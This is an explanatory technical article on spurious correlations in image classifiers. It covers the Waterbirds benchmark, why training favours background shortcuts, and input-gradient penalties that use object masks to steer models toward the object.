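# Supervising explanations with object masks to reduce spurious correlations in image classifiers

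## The Waterbirds problem

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories. People supply photographs labeled with the correct category, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A label identifies the object in the picture but not its location, so the network can use anything that regularly appears with the object as evidence for it. Most photographs of ducks contain water, for example, so a network that detects water will classify most of them correctly without detecting the ducks themselves.

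The statistical link between water and the label "duck" is a spurious correlation. Water is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about and fails when conditions change. The bill, plumage and body shape are core features, which belong to the bird and stay valid wherever the bird is. One proposed solution adds a map of the object's pixels to the training data and penalises the network when an explanation of its answer highlights pixels outside the object. This approach is usually tested on a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds.

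Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, show a typical failure in which a conventionally trained network classifies a waterbird pictured against land as a landbird. The training images had shown waterbirds only against water, and Rao and colleagues attribute the error to the background.

### Construction and groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that depend on the background. They started from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs that includes each bird's species and pixel-level outline. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and every other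 species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

In the training set 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. The remaining 5% of each went onto the other background. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being all the images that share one combination of label and cue. The supplement to *ExMap*, a method that uses heatmaps to discover such groups, lists their sizes:

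| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the training set by more than three to one, and within each class, images with the matching background outnumber the rest by about nineteen to one. Waterbirds on land are therefore the rarest group, with 56 images, or 1.2% of the training set.

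Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation set (images held back for choosing training settings) and the test set, because sets with the training proportions would have held too few mismatched images for a reliable measurement. They noted that a practitioner would normally take the validation set from the training data, so it would have the same skew. A researcher who tunes on the Waterbirds validation set therefore gets help that might not be available in a real application.

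### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the classifier's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background. A high score means that the classifier is accurate on all four.

Worst-group accuracy matters because standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average prediction error over the training images and has no protection against shortcuts. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report that ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but only 72.6% on the worst group. The network was much less accurate when the background didn't match the bird. It classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water correctly, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land.

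The average hardly reflects this, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, not of the test set. Under those weights, Liu and colleagues' four group accuracies average 97.3%. Waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight, so the average would drop by less than a point if the network got every one of them wrong. If every test image counted equally, the same network would score about 86%. In the extreme case, a classifier that used only the background, answering "waterbird" for any water and "landbird" for any land, would average 95% under the training-set weights and score 0% on the worst group.

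Published results for standard training vary mostly in worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' network, after 300 passes through the training set, had the same 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass, the average was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which probably explains much of their higher figure. A ten-point gain over "standard training" therefore means little unless the same experimenters ran both methods and tuned them the same way.

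### Waterbirds-100

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used Sagawa and colleagues' code to generate a harder version. Its training set holds 3,694 landbirds, all on land, and 1,101 waterbirds, all on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land appear only in the validation and test sets. This version is called Waterbirds-100, and the original is then called Waterbirds-95, after the percentage of training images in which the background matches the bird.

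Standard training does far worse on Waterbirds-100 than on Waterbirds-95. Petryk and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 34.3% and 73.1%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a similar drop, from 73.8% to 38.4%. It also reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on a version in which background and bird are unrelated in training. The 95 and 100 versions differ by 240 mismatched images, one in twenty of the training set.

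Removing those images makes the task ambiguous as well as harder. In Waterbirds-95, a rule based on the background gets 240 training images wrong, while a rule based on the bird can get every training image right, so the correct rule can be identified from the labels. In Waterbirds-100, both rules fit every training image, so it is impossible to tell from the images and labels whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or the water.

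Petryk and colleagues showed the ambiguity by keeping the training set unchanged and relabelling the validation and test images by type of background. Standard training reached 72.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.3% when the images were labelled by type of bird. Rao and colleagues ran the same reversal with a different kind of network. Although this network was meant to classify birds, on images of waterbirds on land it was right about the background more often (56.6%) than about the bird (43.4%). The two figures add up to 100% because every wrong answer about the bird in this group is a right answer about the background.

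Methods that give extra weight to rare groups, such as group DRO (which trains against the error of the worst group), can't help here because the rare groups have no training images. The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the labels, and it can leak in through the validation set. Petryk and colleagues kept their validation set balanced, whereas Rao and colleagues describe one in which background and bird agree in every image, as in training. Tuning on a validation set that contains waterbirds on land resolves the ambiguity, so results reported on "Waterbirds-100" are not always results on the same problem.

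### Masks, heatmaps and explanation supervision

An object mask marks which pixels of an image belong to the object. Waterbirds already has masks, because the CUB outlines used to cut out the birds can be reused in training. For most other datasets, someone has to draw them. A bounding box, a rectangle around the object, takes much less work to draw but includes some background at the corners. Rao and colleagues used boxes, and on Waterbirds-100 they did so for a random 1% of the training images, or about 48 pictures. Petryk and colleagues avoided drawing by using CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to mark the region that best fits the phrase "a photo of a bird". Whoever makes the mask must already know the task, because for a scenery classifier the right mask for the same picture is everything except the bird.

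A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, scores how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. Some methods compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, which gives a detailed but often noisy map. Others take the scores from a late layer of the network. Petryk and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a widely used method of this second kind. It produced a grid of only seven by seven cells per image, which they then enlarged to the size of the picture. They also used heatmaps from another method to check how often the highest score fell on the bird after standard training. It did in 60.0% of cases on Waterbirds-95 and 46.5% on Waterbirds-100. These figures call for some caution because a heatmap is an estimate, and Rao and colleagues warn that many methods do not faithfully reflect what drives the network's prediction.

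Explanation supervision trains a classifier with annotations of relevant or irrelevant image regions in addition to labels. In its best-known form, the network produces an answer and a heatmap for each annotated training image, and training jointly reduces a penalty for wrong answers and a "heatmap penalty" for heatmap scores outside the object mask. Another form, mask-based augmentation, uses the mask to alter the training image itself, for instance by hiding or replacing the background. In both forms, the mask is meant to show which part of the image matters, which the Waterbirds-100 labels don't determine. The trained network needs no mask to classify new images. However, the heatmap is only an estimate of what the answer depends on, so training with the heatmap penalty could move the heatmap onto the bird while the answer still depends on the water.

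### Flaws of the benchmark

Waterbirds is artificial. Each pasted bird keeps the lighting and scale of its original photograph, and all the backgrounds come from four categories of place. The dataset is also close to the most favourable case for masks, because the object and the shortcut occupy separate pixels by construction. Petryk and colleagues state that their method only applies to biases of this sort, and not, for example, to an age classifier that picks up on race, where no outline could separate the two.

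The images also contain mistakes, as Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) noted in *MaskTune*, which proposes hiding the regions a trained network relied on and then training it a little further. Some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so after the pasting, an image labelled "landbird" could contain both a landbird and a waterbird. The researchers removed such images by hand and corrected the labels of some landbird species that had been labelled as waterbirds because of similar names. On the cleaned dataset, standard training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group.

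They compared this figure with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published, which would make the flaws responsible for about twenty points. That estimate is too high, because they did not report a run of their own network on the uncorrected images, and Liu and colleagues had already reached 72.6% on the uncorrected dataset by tuning. Against that baseline the gain is about eight points, and some of it may still come from differences in training. A gain of that size still matters, because later papers often claim improvements that are no larger. In addition to the stray birds in the backgrounds, some images contain people, as misclassified examples in the supplement to *ExMap* show.

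In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Group DRO already reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy, and they cite work in which balancing the two classes removed most of the difficulty. The claim about balancing is less secure, because when Petryk and colleagues weighted the classes equally on Waterbirds-95, worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

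Success on Waterbirds is good evidence that a method handles strong background shortcuts, but it is a poor guide to performance on other problems. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested whether standard training fails on some groups in each benchmark, whether the scores separate one method from another, and whether the ranking of methods agrees with that of benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds passed all three tests. They also built a copy with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land, and it behaved much like the original, so the effect does not depend on the original backgrounds. However, the method that ranked first on Waterbirds ranked second to last on NICO++, a benchmark where spurious correlation contributes little to the difficulty.

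Partly for these reasons, researchers also test on other image sets, four of which recur in work on masks. Spawrious, by Lynch and colleagues, consists of about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and the pairing of breed and background changes between training and test. ImageNet is the standard large collection of labelled photographs, and Hard ImageNet supplies object masks for ImageNet categories whose usual surroundings are strong spurious cues. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that such cues matter more in ImageNet pictures where the object is small. ImageNet-BG uses ordinary ImageNet photographs to test dependence on the background, but Bell and colleagues found that standard training does almost equally well on all its groups, so a remedy has little room to improve the results. Decoy MNIST, the simplest of the four, consists of handwritten digits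 with a grey patch near the edge, whose shade indicates the digit in training but is random at test.

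## Why training favours the background

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps. At each step it computes how a slight change in each weight would change the average error, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Because the error is an average over all the images, a strong cue that is usually right can gain weight faster than a weak cue that is always right. A model with only two weights can show this.

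### A model with two cues

Let the label be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and give each image two features. The background feature has size 1, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the images. The bird feature's sign always matches the label, but its size is 0.3, because differences between birds are fainter than differences between a lake and a forest. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which is positive for "waterbird". The margin is the score times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The model is logistic, so its error on each image is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

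With both weights at zero, every margin is zero and every image has the same influence. The first gradient for the background is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, because the mismatched images cancel a small part of the contribution from the others. For the bird it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After one step of size 1, the weights equal these values, so a waterbird on land has a margin of 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.405 and the model classifies it as a landbird. A waterbird on water has a margin of 0.495.

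On the next step, the weights rise to about 0.78 and 0.27, and the margin on the mismatched images falls to −0.70. Each mismatched image now has more influence than each matched one, but there are nineteen matched images for every mismatched one, so the background weight keeps growing until about step 50, when it reaches about 2.5. The model needs roughly 250 steps to classify the mismatched images correctly.

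According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut dominates early learning in this kind of model if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the share of images in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Here the background's strength times (2α − 1) is 1 × 0.9, which is three times the core feature's strength of 0.3. With these strengths, the background would get the larger first gradient whenever it agreed with the label in more than 65% of the images. In simulations with linear models, the highest loss on mismatched examples changed at the boundary the condition predicts.

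### What happens in the long run

If some set of weights classifies every training image correctly, training a logistic model for a long time turns its weights towards the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. When the training set includes mismatched images, any weight on the background, positive or negative, lowers the margin of one group or another. The maximum-margin solution therefore gives the background zero weight.

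When the training set has no mismatched images, as in Waterbirds-100, training never removes the background weight. Every image gives a gradient in the same proportions, so the ratio of the background weight to the bird weight is 1 to 0.3 after every step. The bird contributes even less to the score, 0.09 for every 1 from the background, because its smaller weight multiplies a smaller feature. The model misclassifies every mismatched test image, however long it trains.

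Even on Waterbirds-95 the correction is very slow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that in models of this kind the background's share of the score, relative to the bird's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so squaring the number of steps only halves it. This is because gradients shrink as the margins grow, so the later steps that could undo the first ones are tiny. In the two-cue model, the background weight settles near 1.47 while the bird weight keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

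Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for this effect in neural networks. They took images in which an added cue was unrelated to the label and copied those where the cue agreed with the label until they outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Copying adds no new images to fit, so it does not change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks still came to depend more on the cue. In practice, training stops long before it reaches that solution. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained only the final layer of networks on Waterbirds and two other datasets, and the layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

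### Memorising the exceptions

The two-cue model leaves out memorisation. It can classify a waterbird on land correctly only by using the bird feature, so it eventually has to learn that feature. A large network can instead memorise the few mismatched images by details that occur in no other picture, such as a particular branch or patch of light. It can then reach zero training error while still using the background for every other image, and what it has memorised doesn't help it classify new images.

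In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern on Waterbirds. They passed the images through a fixed network, converted its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a logistic model on those features, giving the rare groups extra weight. With 90 features, the model misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Models large enough to make no training errors misclassified at least 42.4% of the worst group in testing.

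In their explanation, a model that uses the background has to memorise only the mismatched images, of which Waterbirds has 240, while a model that uses the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. If the bird cue is noisy, that can be a fixed fraction of all 4,795 images. Memorising an image adds to the model's total weight, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest total, so it favours the background when mismatched images are few and birds are hard to tell apart. Removing matched images until all four groups were equally large reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models did better on the worst group.

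Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images takes larger weights, even when the bird cue has no noise and identifies every image correctly. Smaller weights suffice if the classifier uses the background to fit the majority of images and the bird to fit only the minority with mismatched backgrounds. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the mismatched images alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the images, in both cases without the background. For a background cue of size 1, they proved that its weight in the maximum-margin solution is at least 1 − 2√r, which is above 0.5 when r is below 1/16. Reversing the background lowers an image's margin by twice this weight, so a weight above 0.5 means that an image with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

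There is also evidence of memorisation inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with a small set of neurons (the network's computing units) sharply lowered accuracy on the rare groups but hardly affected it on the common ones. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that it took fewer neurons to change the prediction for an image from a rare group than for one from a common group. Both results suggest that a few neurons store the rare images individually. High training accuracy on waterbirds on land is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise waterbirds.

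### Simplicity bias

In the two-cue model, the background is simply the larger number. Real cues also differ in complexity, and networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough on its own to predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect.

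Shah and colleagues also joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, with both halves always matching the label. Their networks used only the digit, even when the networks were larger or several were combined. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later reported that the highest-ranked components of trained networks do respond to the photograph.

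Theory supports such a bias, at least for small networks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the one direction that separates them, however many complex features are also available. They found that networks trained on Waterbirds also depended on only a few directions in the input. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task where the true rule depends on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a single input. The network starts to learn both, but if the shortcut correlates strongly enough with the label, it later suppresses the true rule.

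The strength of the bias varies with the data and the training method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. For a small dataset, "water means waterbird" plus a list of exceptions is a short description. In a dataset a hundred times larger with the same 5% of exceptions, the list is a hundred times longer, and a complicated rule about birds may become the shorter description. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. On digits with an added pixel as the shortcut, stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright.

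The background is less clearly the simpler cue in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background matched in 95% of the training images and 36.1% when they always matched. These results were close to theirs for classifying birds, so each cue interfered with classifying the other to about the same degree. In the similar reversal by Petryk and colleagues, the background was much the stronger cue, so the relative strength of the two cues seems to depend on how the network was trained.

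### When networks abandon shortcuts

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) propose a theory to predict when a network will stop using a shortcut. They attribute this change mainly to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. They assume that a network can fit its training data using either the shortcut or the real features, that it finds the shortcut first, and that the shortcut solution has the larger norm (here, the sum of the squared weights). Under these assumptions, weight decay slowly moves the network from the shortcut towards the real features.

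The predicted delay is proportional to ln(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where V₁ and V₂ are the norms of the shortcut and real-feature solutions, η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. The logarithm appears because each step multiplies the norm by the same factor. With a step size of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 and a tenfold difference in norm, the delay is on the order of 23,000 steps. If the decay is too weak, the shortcut persists, and if it is too strong, the network learns very little.

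The evidence for this theory is mixed. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to small photographs from ten categories, with the colour matching the category in 95% of the training images, and tested on photographs without borders. Their small network did no better with intermediate decay (55–58% accuracy) than with weak decay (58–69%), and it did worst with strong decay (26–44%). A larger network did best with intermediate decay, but the predicted relation between delay and decay did not hold. When the border always matched the category, the small network scored 10.2%, about what guessing would give.

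Decay did not help on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at every strength tested. Truong and Truong argue that their theory doesn't apply here because background texture affects every level of the network. The simpler explanation is that they trained a small network from scratch on fewer than 5,000 images. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained from scratch and got 6.9% with a much larger network.

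The assumption that the shortcut has the larger norm is a deeper problem, because Truong and Truong themselves argue in one passage that it has the smaller one. In the two-cue model without mismatched images, reaching a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the background alone or 3.3 on the bird alone, so weight decay favours the background. The memorisation argument implies the same for large networks. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold in one set of runs on Waterbirds-95, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. Without random cropping and flipping of the training images, it fell only from 73.4% to 66.4%. Weight decay therefore does not reliably prevent background shortcuts.

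### Whether the network learns the bird at all

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have learned nothing about birds, or it may recognise the bird but give the background too much weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues tested their networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design, trained first on ImageNet and then on Waterbirds.

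| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, all four networks did almost equally well, including the one that had never seen a mismatched image. That network had learned to tell the birds apart, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions. The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, so unfamiliar backgrounds can reduce accuracy as much as a learned shortcut can.

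Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for the bird alone and the background alone added up to approximately its score for the whole image. In this respect, a large network behaves much like the two-cue model, where the score is exactly such a sum.

If the features are there and only their weights are wrong, changing the weights should be enough. The last layer of a ResNet-50 combines 2,048 numbers from the earlier layers into a weighted sum for each class. Deep feature reweighting, proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, this takes about 500 validation images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

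They then removed every mismatched image from the first stage of training, which left worst-group accuracy at 31.9%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set raised it to 89.9%. That set held at most 224 images, because it was drawn from the original training data, where the smallest of the four groups has 56. The earlier layers had therefore learned usable information about birds from images in which the background always matched the bird.

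### The limits of retraining the last layer

Much of that information came from ImageNet, before the network learned the shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%. When they instead took an ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. The small size of Waterbirds probably explains part of the low from-scratch result, because the same method reached 85.0% from scratch on CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour.

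A new last layer can also succeed with features that the network learned for some other purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits alone, then retrained the last layer to classify a second picture placed below the digit. This gave 92.1% accuracy on coats and dresses but only 61.4% on cars and trucks. The results were about the same when the networks had trained on both pictures with a perfect correlation between them, so in those two cases the networks had learned little about the second picture from that training. When the correlation was 99% or less, they had clearly learned about the second picture. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that two-layer networks learn core features well only when those features contain little noise, which is another reason not to assume that a network will always have learned them.

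Even where the features exist, the last layer may be unable to separate them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used pictures made of a digit and a photograph, with the photograph as the core feature. They replaced each half in turn and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the effect after standard training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on data without the shortcut. They attribute the gap to a step just before the last layer that averages each feature over the whole image. The responses to the digit and the photograph are mostly in different places before this step, but averaging mixes them into the same numbers. Replacing the plain average with one that learns which places to use raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. On Waterbirds, an object mask could supply this kind of location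 information directly.

The most practical limit is the need for balanced images. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the retraining set and found that retraining helped only when the set was better balanced than the original one. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the new information in the balanced images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that very few such images may be available when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. The Waterbirds-100 training set has no such images.

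Pretrained networks on Waterbirds rely on the background mostly because of how they weight their features, and only slightly because they lack features for the bird. A mask therefore only has to teach such a network which of its existing features to use. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest using masks or heatmaps to guide the last layer when balanced images are lacking. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand pictures is a harder case, because it may have no good bird features to use once the background is ruled out.

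## Penalising the input gradient outside the object

A heatmap penalty needs a measure of how much the network's output depends on pixels outside the object. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the input gradient as this measure and added a penalty on it to the loss that training minimises. Many later heatmap penalties are variations on theirs.

### The input gradient

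An input gradient measures how an output of the network changes with each pixel value while the weights stay fixed. It has one number for every pixel value, so it can serve as a heatmap.

Speed was one reason for choosing the input gradient. The network changes at every training step, so each step needs new heatmaps for the annotated images in use. Ross and colleagues found that LIME, a popular method that repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output, took 1.54 seconds for a small picture of a digit, while the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. The input gradient is also a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly.

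### The loss and one training step

For a single image, the loss is

L = −log p(y) + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ², where S = Σₖ log pₖ.

Here p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label, xᵢ is the i-th pixel value, wⱼ is the j-th weight, and S is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so for a bird photograph A is the inverse of the object mask. The three terms are the usual penalty for wrong answers, the heatmap penalty and ordinary weight decay, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two. For an image without a mask, A is 0 everywhere and the heatmap penalty is zero, so annotated and unannotated images can go into the same batch.

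A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes the class probabilities from the pixels. A backward pass through the layers then computes the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels, which form the input gradient. The program sets this gradient to zero inside the object, sums the squares of the remaining values and adds the result to the other two terms of the loss.

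To reduce the total loss, the program needs its derivative with respect to every weight. The heatmap penalty is already made of derivatives, so this second backward pass has to differentiate them again, to find how the derivative at each background pixel would change if each weight changed. Software can do this automatically, without building the full table of second derivatives.

The technique, known as double backpropagation, is older than its use with masks. Ross (2018) recounts in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that Drucker and Le Cun used it in 1992 to make networks less sensitive to all their inputs alike. Etmann (2019) points out in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that penalising the gradient of each class output separately multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Ross and colleagues avoid this by summing over the classes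 before differentiating. Etmann also shows that in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input, the gradient jumps as the weights change. The penalised loss therefore has sudden steps, although averaging over a batch makes them mostly harmless.

### Why the penalty only shrinks gradients

Ross and colleagues chose to penalise gradients outside the object rather than reward large gradients on it, because even relevant pixels should often have small gradients. For example, a slight change to a clear photograph of a duck should not alter the answer, so the gradient should be small everywhere, including on the duck. Also, no one knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for an irrelevant one.

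The penalty discourages the network from using the background, but the network has to learn to use the bird from the labels. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the background because people draw masks imprecisely, and a penalty still lets the network partly use pixels that a mask wrongly excludes.

λ₁ is harder to set than most training options. People usually try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, but if the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, this favours networks that use it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the heatmap penalty and the label error are similar in size, which in most of their experiments meant λ₁ = 1,000. A value ten times higher or lower made little difference, but at much higher values the penalty outweighed the label error and the network did no better than chance. This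 rule needs no mismatched images, so it would work even on Waterbirds-100 with a validation set as skewed as the training set.

### The penalty in the two-cue model

The two-cue model from the previous section shows what the heatmap penalty does when background and bird always match. The background feature has size 1 and the bird feature has size 0.3. Let p be the model's probability for "waterbird", so that S = ln p + ln(1 − p). The derivative of S with respect to the score is 1 − 2p, and the derivative of the score with respect to the background feature is the background weight. The penalty on the background is therefore (1 − 2p)² times the square of the background weight.

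At p = 0.9 this is 0.64 times the squared weight. At p = 0.5 it is zero, however large the weight, because S is greatest when both classes are equally likely and so has no slope there. The penalty is strongest for confident predictions, which are the ones a successful shortcut produces. Penalising the gradient of p itself would make the penalty weaker as confidence grows. That gradient is p(1 − p) times the weight, so at p = 0.9 its square is 0.0081 times the squared weight. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice.

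With λ₁ = 1, a step size of 1 and no weight decay, the first step is the same as without the penalty, because the background weight starts at zero. This step raises the background weight to 0.5 and the bird weight to 0.15. The background weight peaks at about 0.73 after the second step and then declines, while the bird weight keeps growing. After fewer than 30 steps, the bird contributes more to the score than the background, so the model classifies mismatched images correctly, which it never does without the penalty. By about step 150, p has reached 0.9 and the bird supplies about 96% of the score.

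The penalty also slows the growth of the bird weight. Because (1 − 2p)² falls as the model becomes less confident, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering either weight. On the third step, the penalty cancels more than half of the increase in the bird weight that training on the labels alone would have produced. The effect fades as the background weight shrinks.

This model is a very favourable case because its background is a single feature with its own weight and its score has the same slope everywhere. A small gradient at the training images therefore guarantees that the background has little effect on any image. A neural network's output, however, can be flat around each training image and still change when the whole background does. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) proves that small gradients at the training images are not enough to rule this out.

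### GradMask

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, proposed a similar penalty for medical scans, with the tumour or organ as the object. Their simpler version penalises the gradient of the score for the "diseased" class outside the mask. Their main version uses the difference between the two class scores, and adds this to the usual error:

‖ (1 − M) · ∂|s₁ − s₀|/∂x ‖

Here M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, s₁ and s₀ are the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The penalty uses the difference between the scores because a pixel that raises both equally doesn't affect the decision.

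For any network with two classes, the gradient of S is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of s₁ − s₀. The two methods therefore penalise the same heatmap, except that Ross and colleagues scale it by the network's confidence and square it. In the two-cue model, GradMask's penalty is the size of the background weight whatever the value of p, so it still applies in full to an image at p = 0.5, which adds nothing to the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

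The evidence for GradMask is weak. Simpson and colleagues trained on 64 or 128 scans at a time and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one. With GradMask, the AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.027 on three datasets and fell by 0.028 on the fourth, a set of brain tumour scans. Most of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

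*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared the two penalties on artificial images. The network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct class in training but the wrong class at test. With standard training, the network relied entirely on the box and had a test AUC of zero. Both penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and neither penalty reached the best possible accuracy. The instability may matter in practice, because it occurred even after Viviano and colleagues had searched for good settings for each method.

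### Two rules that fit equally well

Ross and colleagues first tested their penalty on a problem with the same ambiguity as Waterbirds-100. They generated five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could classify every training image correctly using either rule. With standard training, it used the corner rule every time.

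Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the top row. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every batch included annotated pictures. For intermediate numbers of annotations and penalty strengths, the network mixed the two rules.

They measured the switch by where the largest input gradients fell. The penalty acts directly on those gradients, so this result alone can't show that the network changed its rule. A further test, in which they penalised both the corners and the top row, gives some evidence that it did. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, as it should if the network could no longer use either rule. They caution that this took a penalty strong enough to make the accuracy figure hard to interpret.

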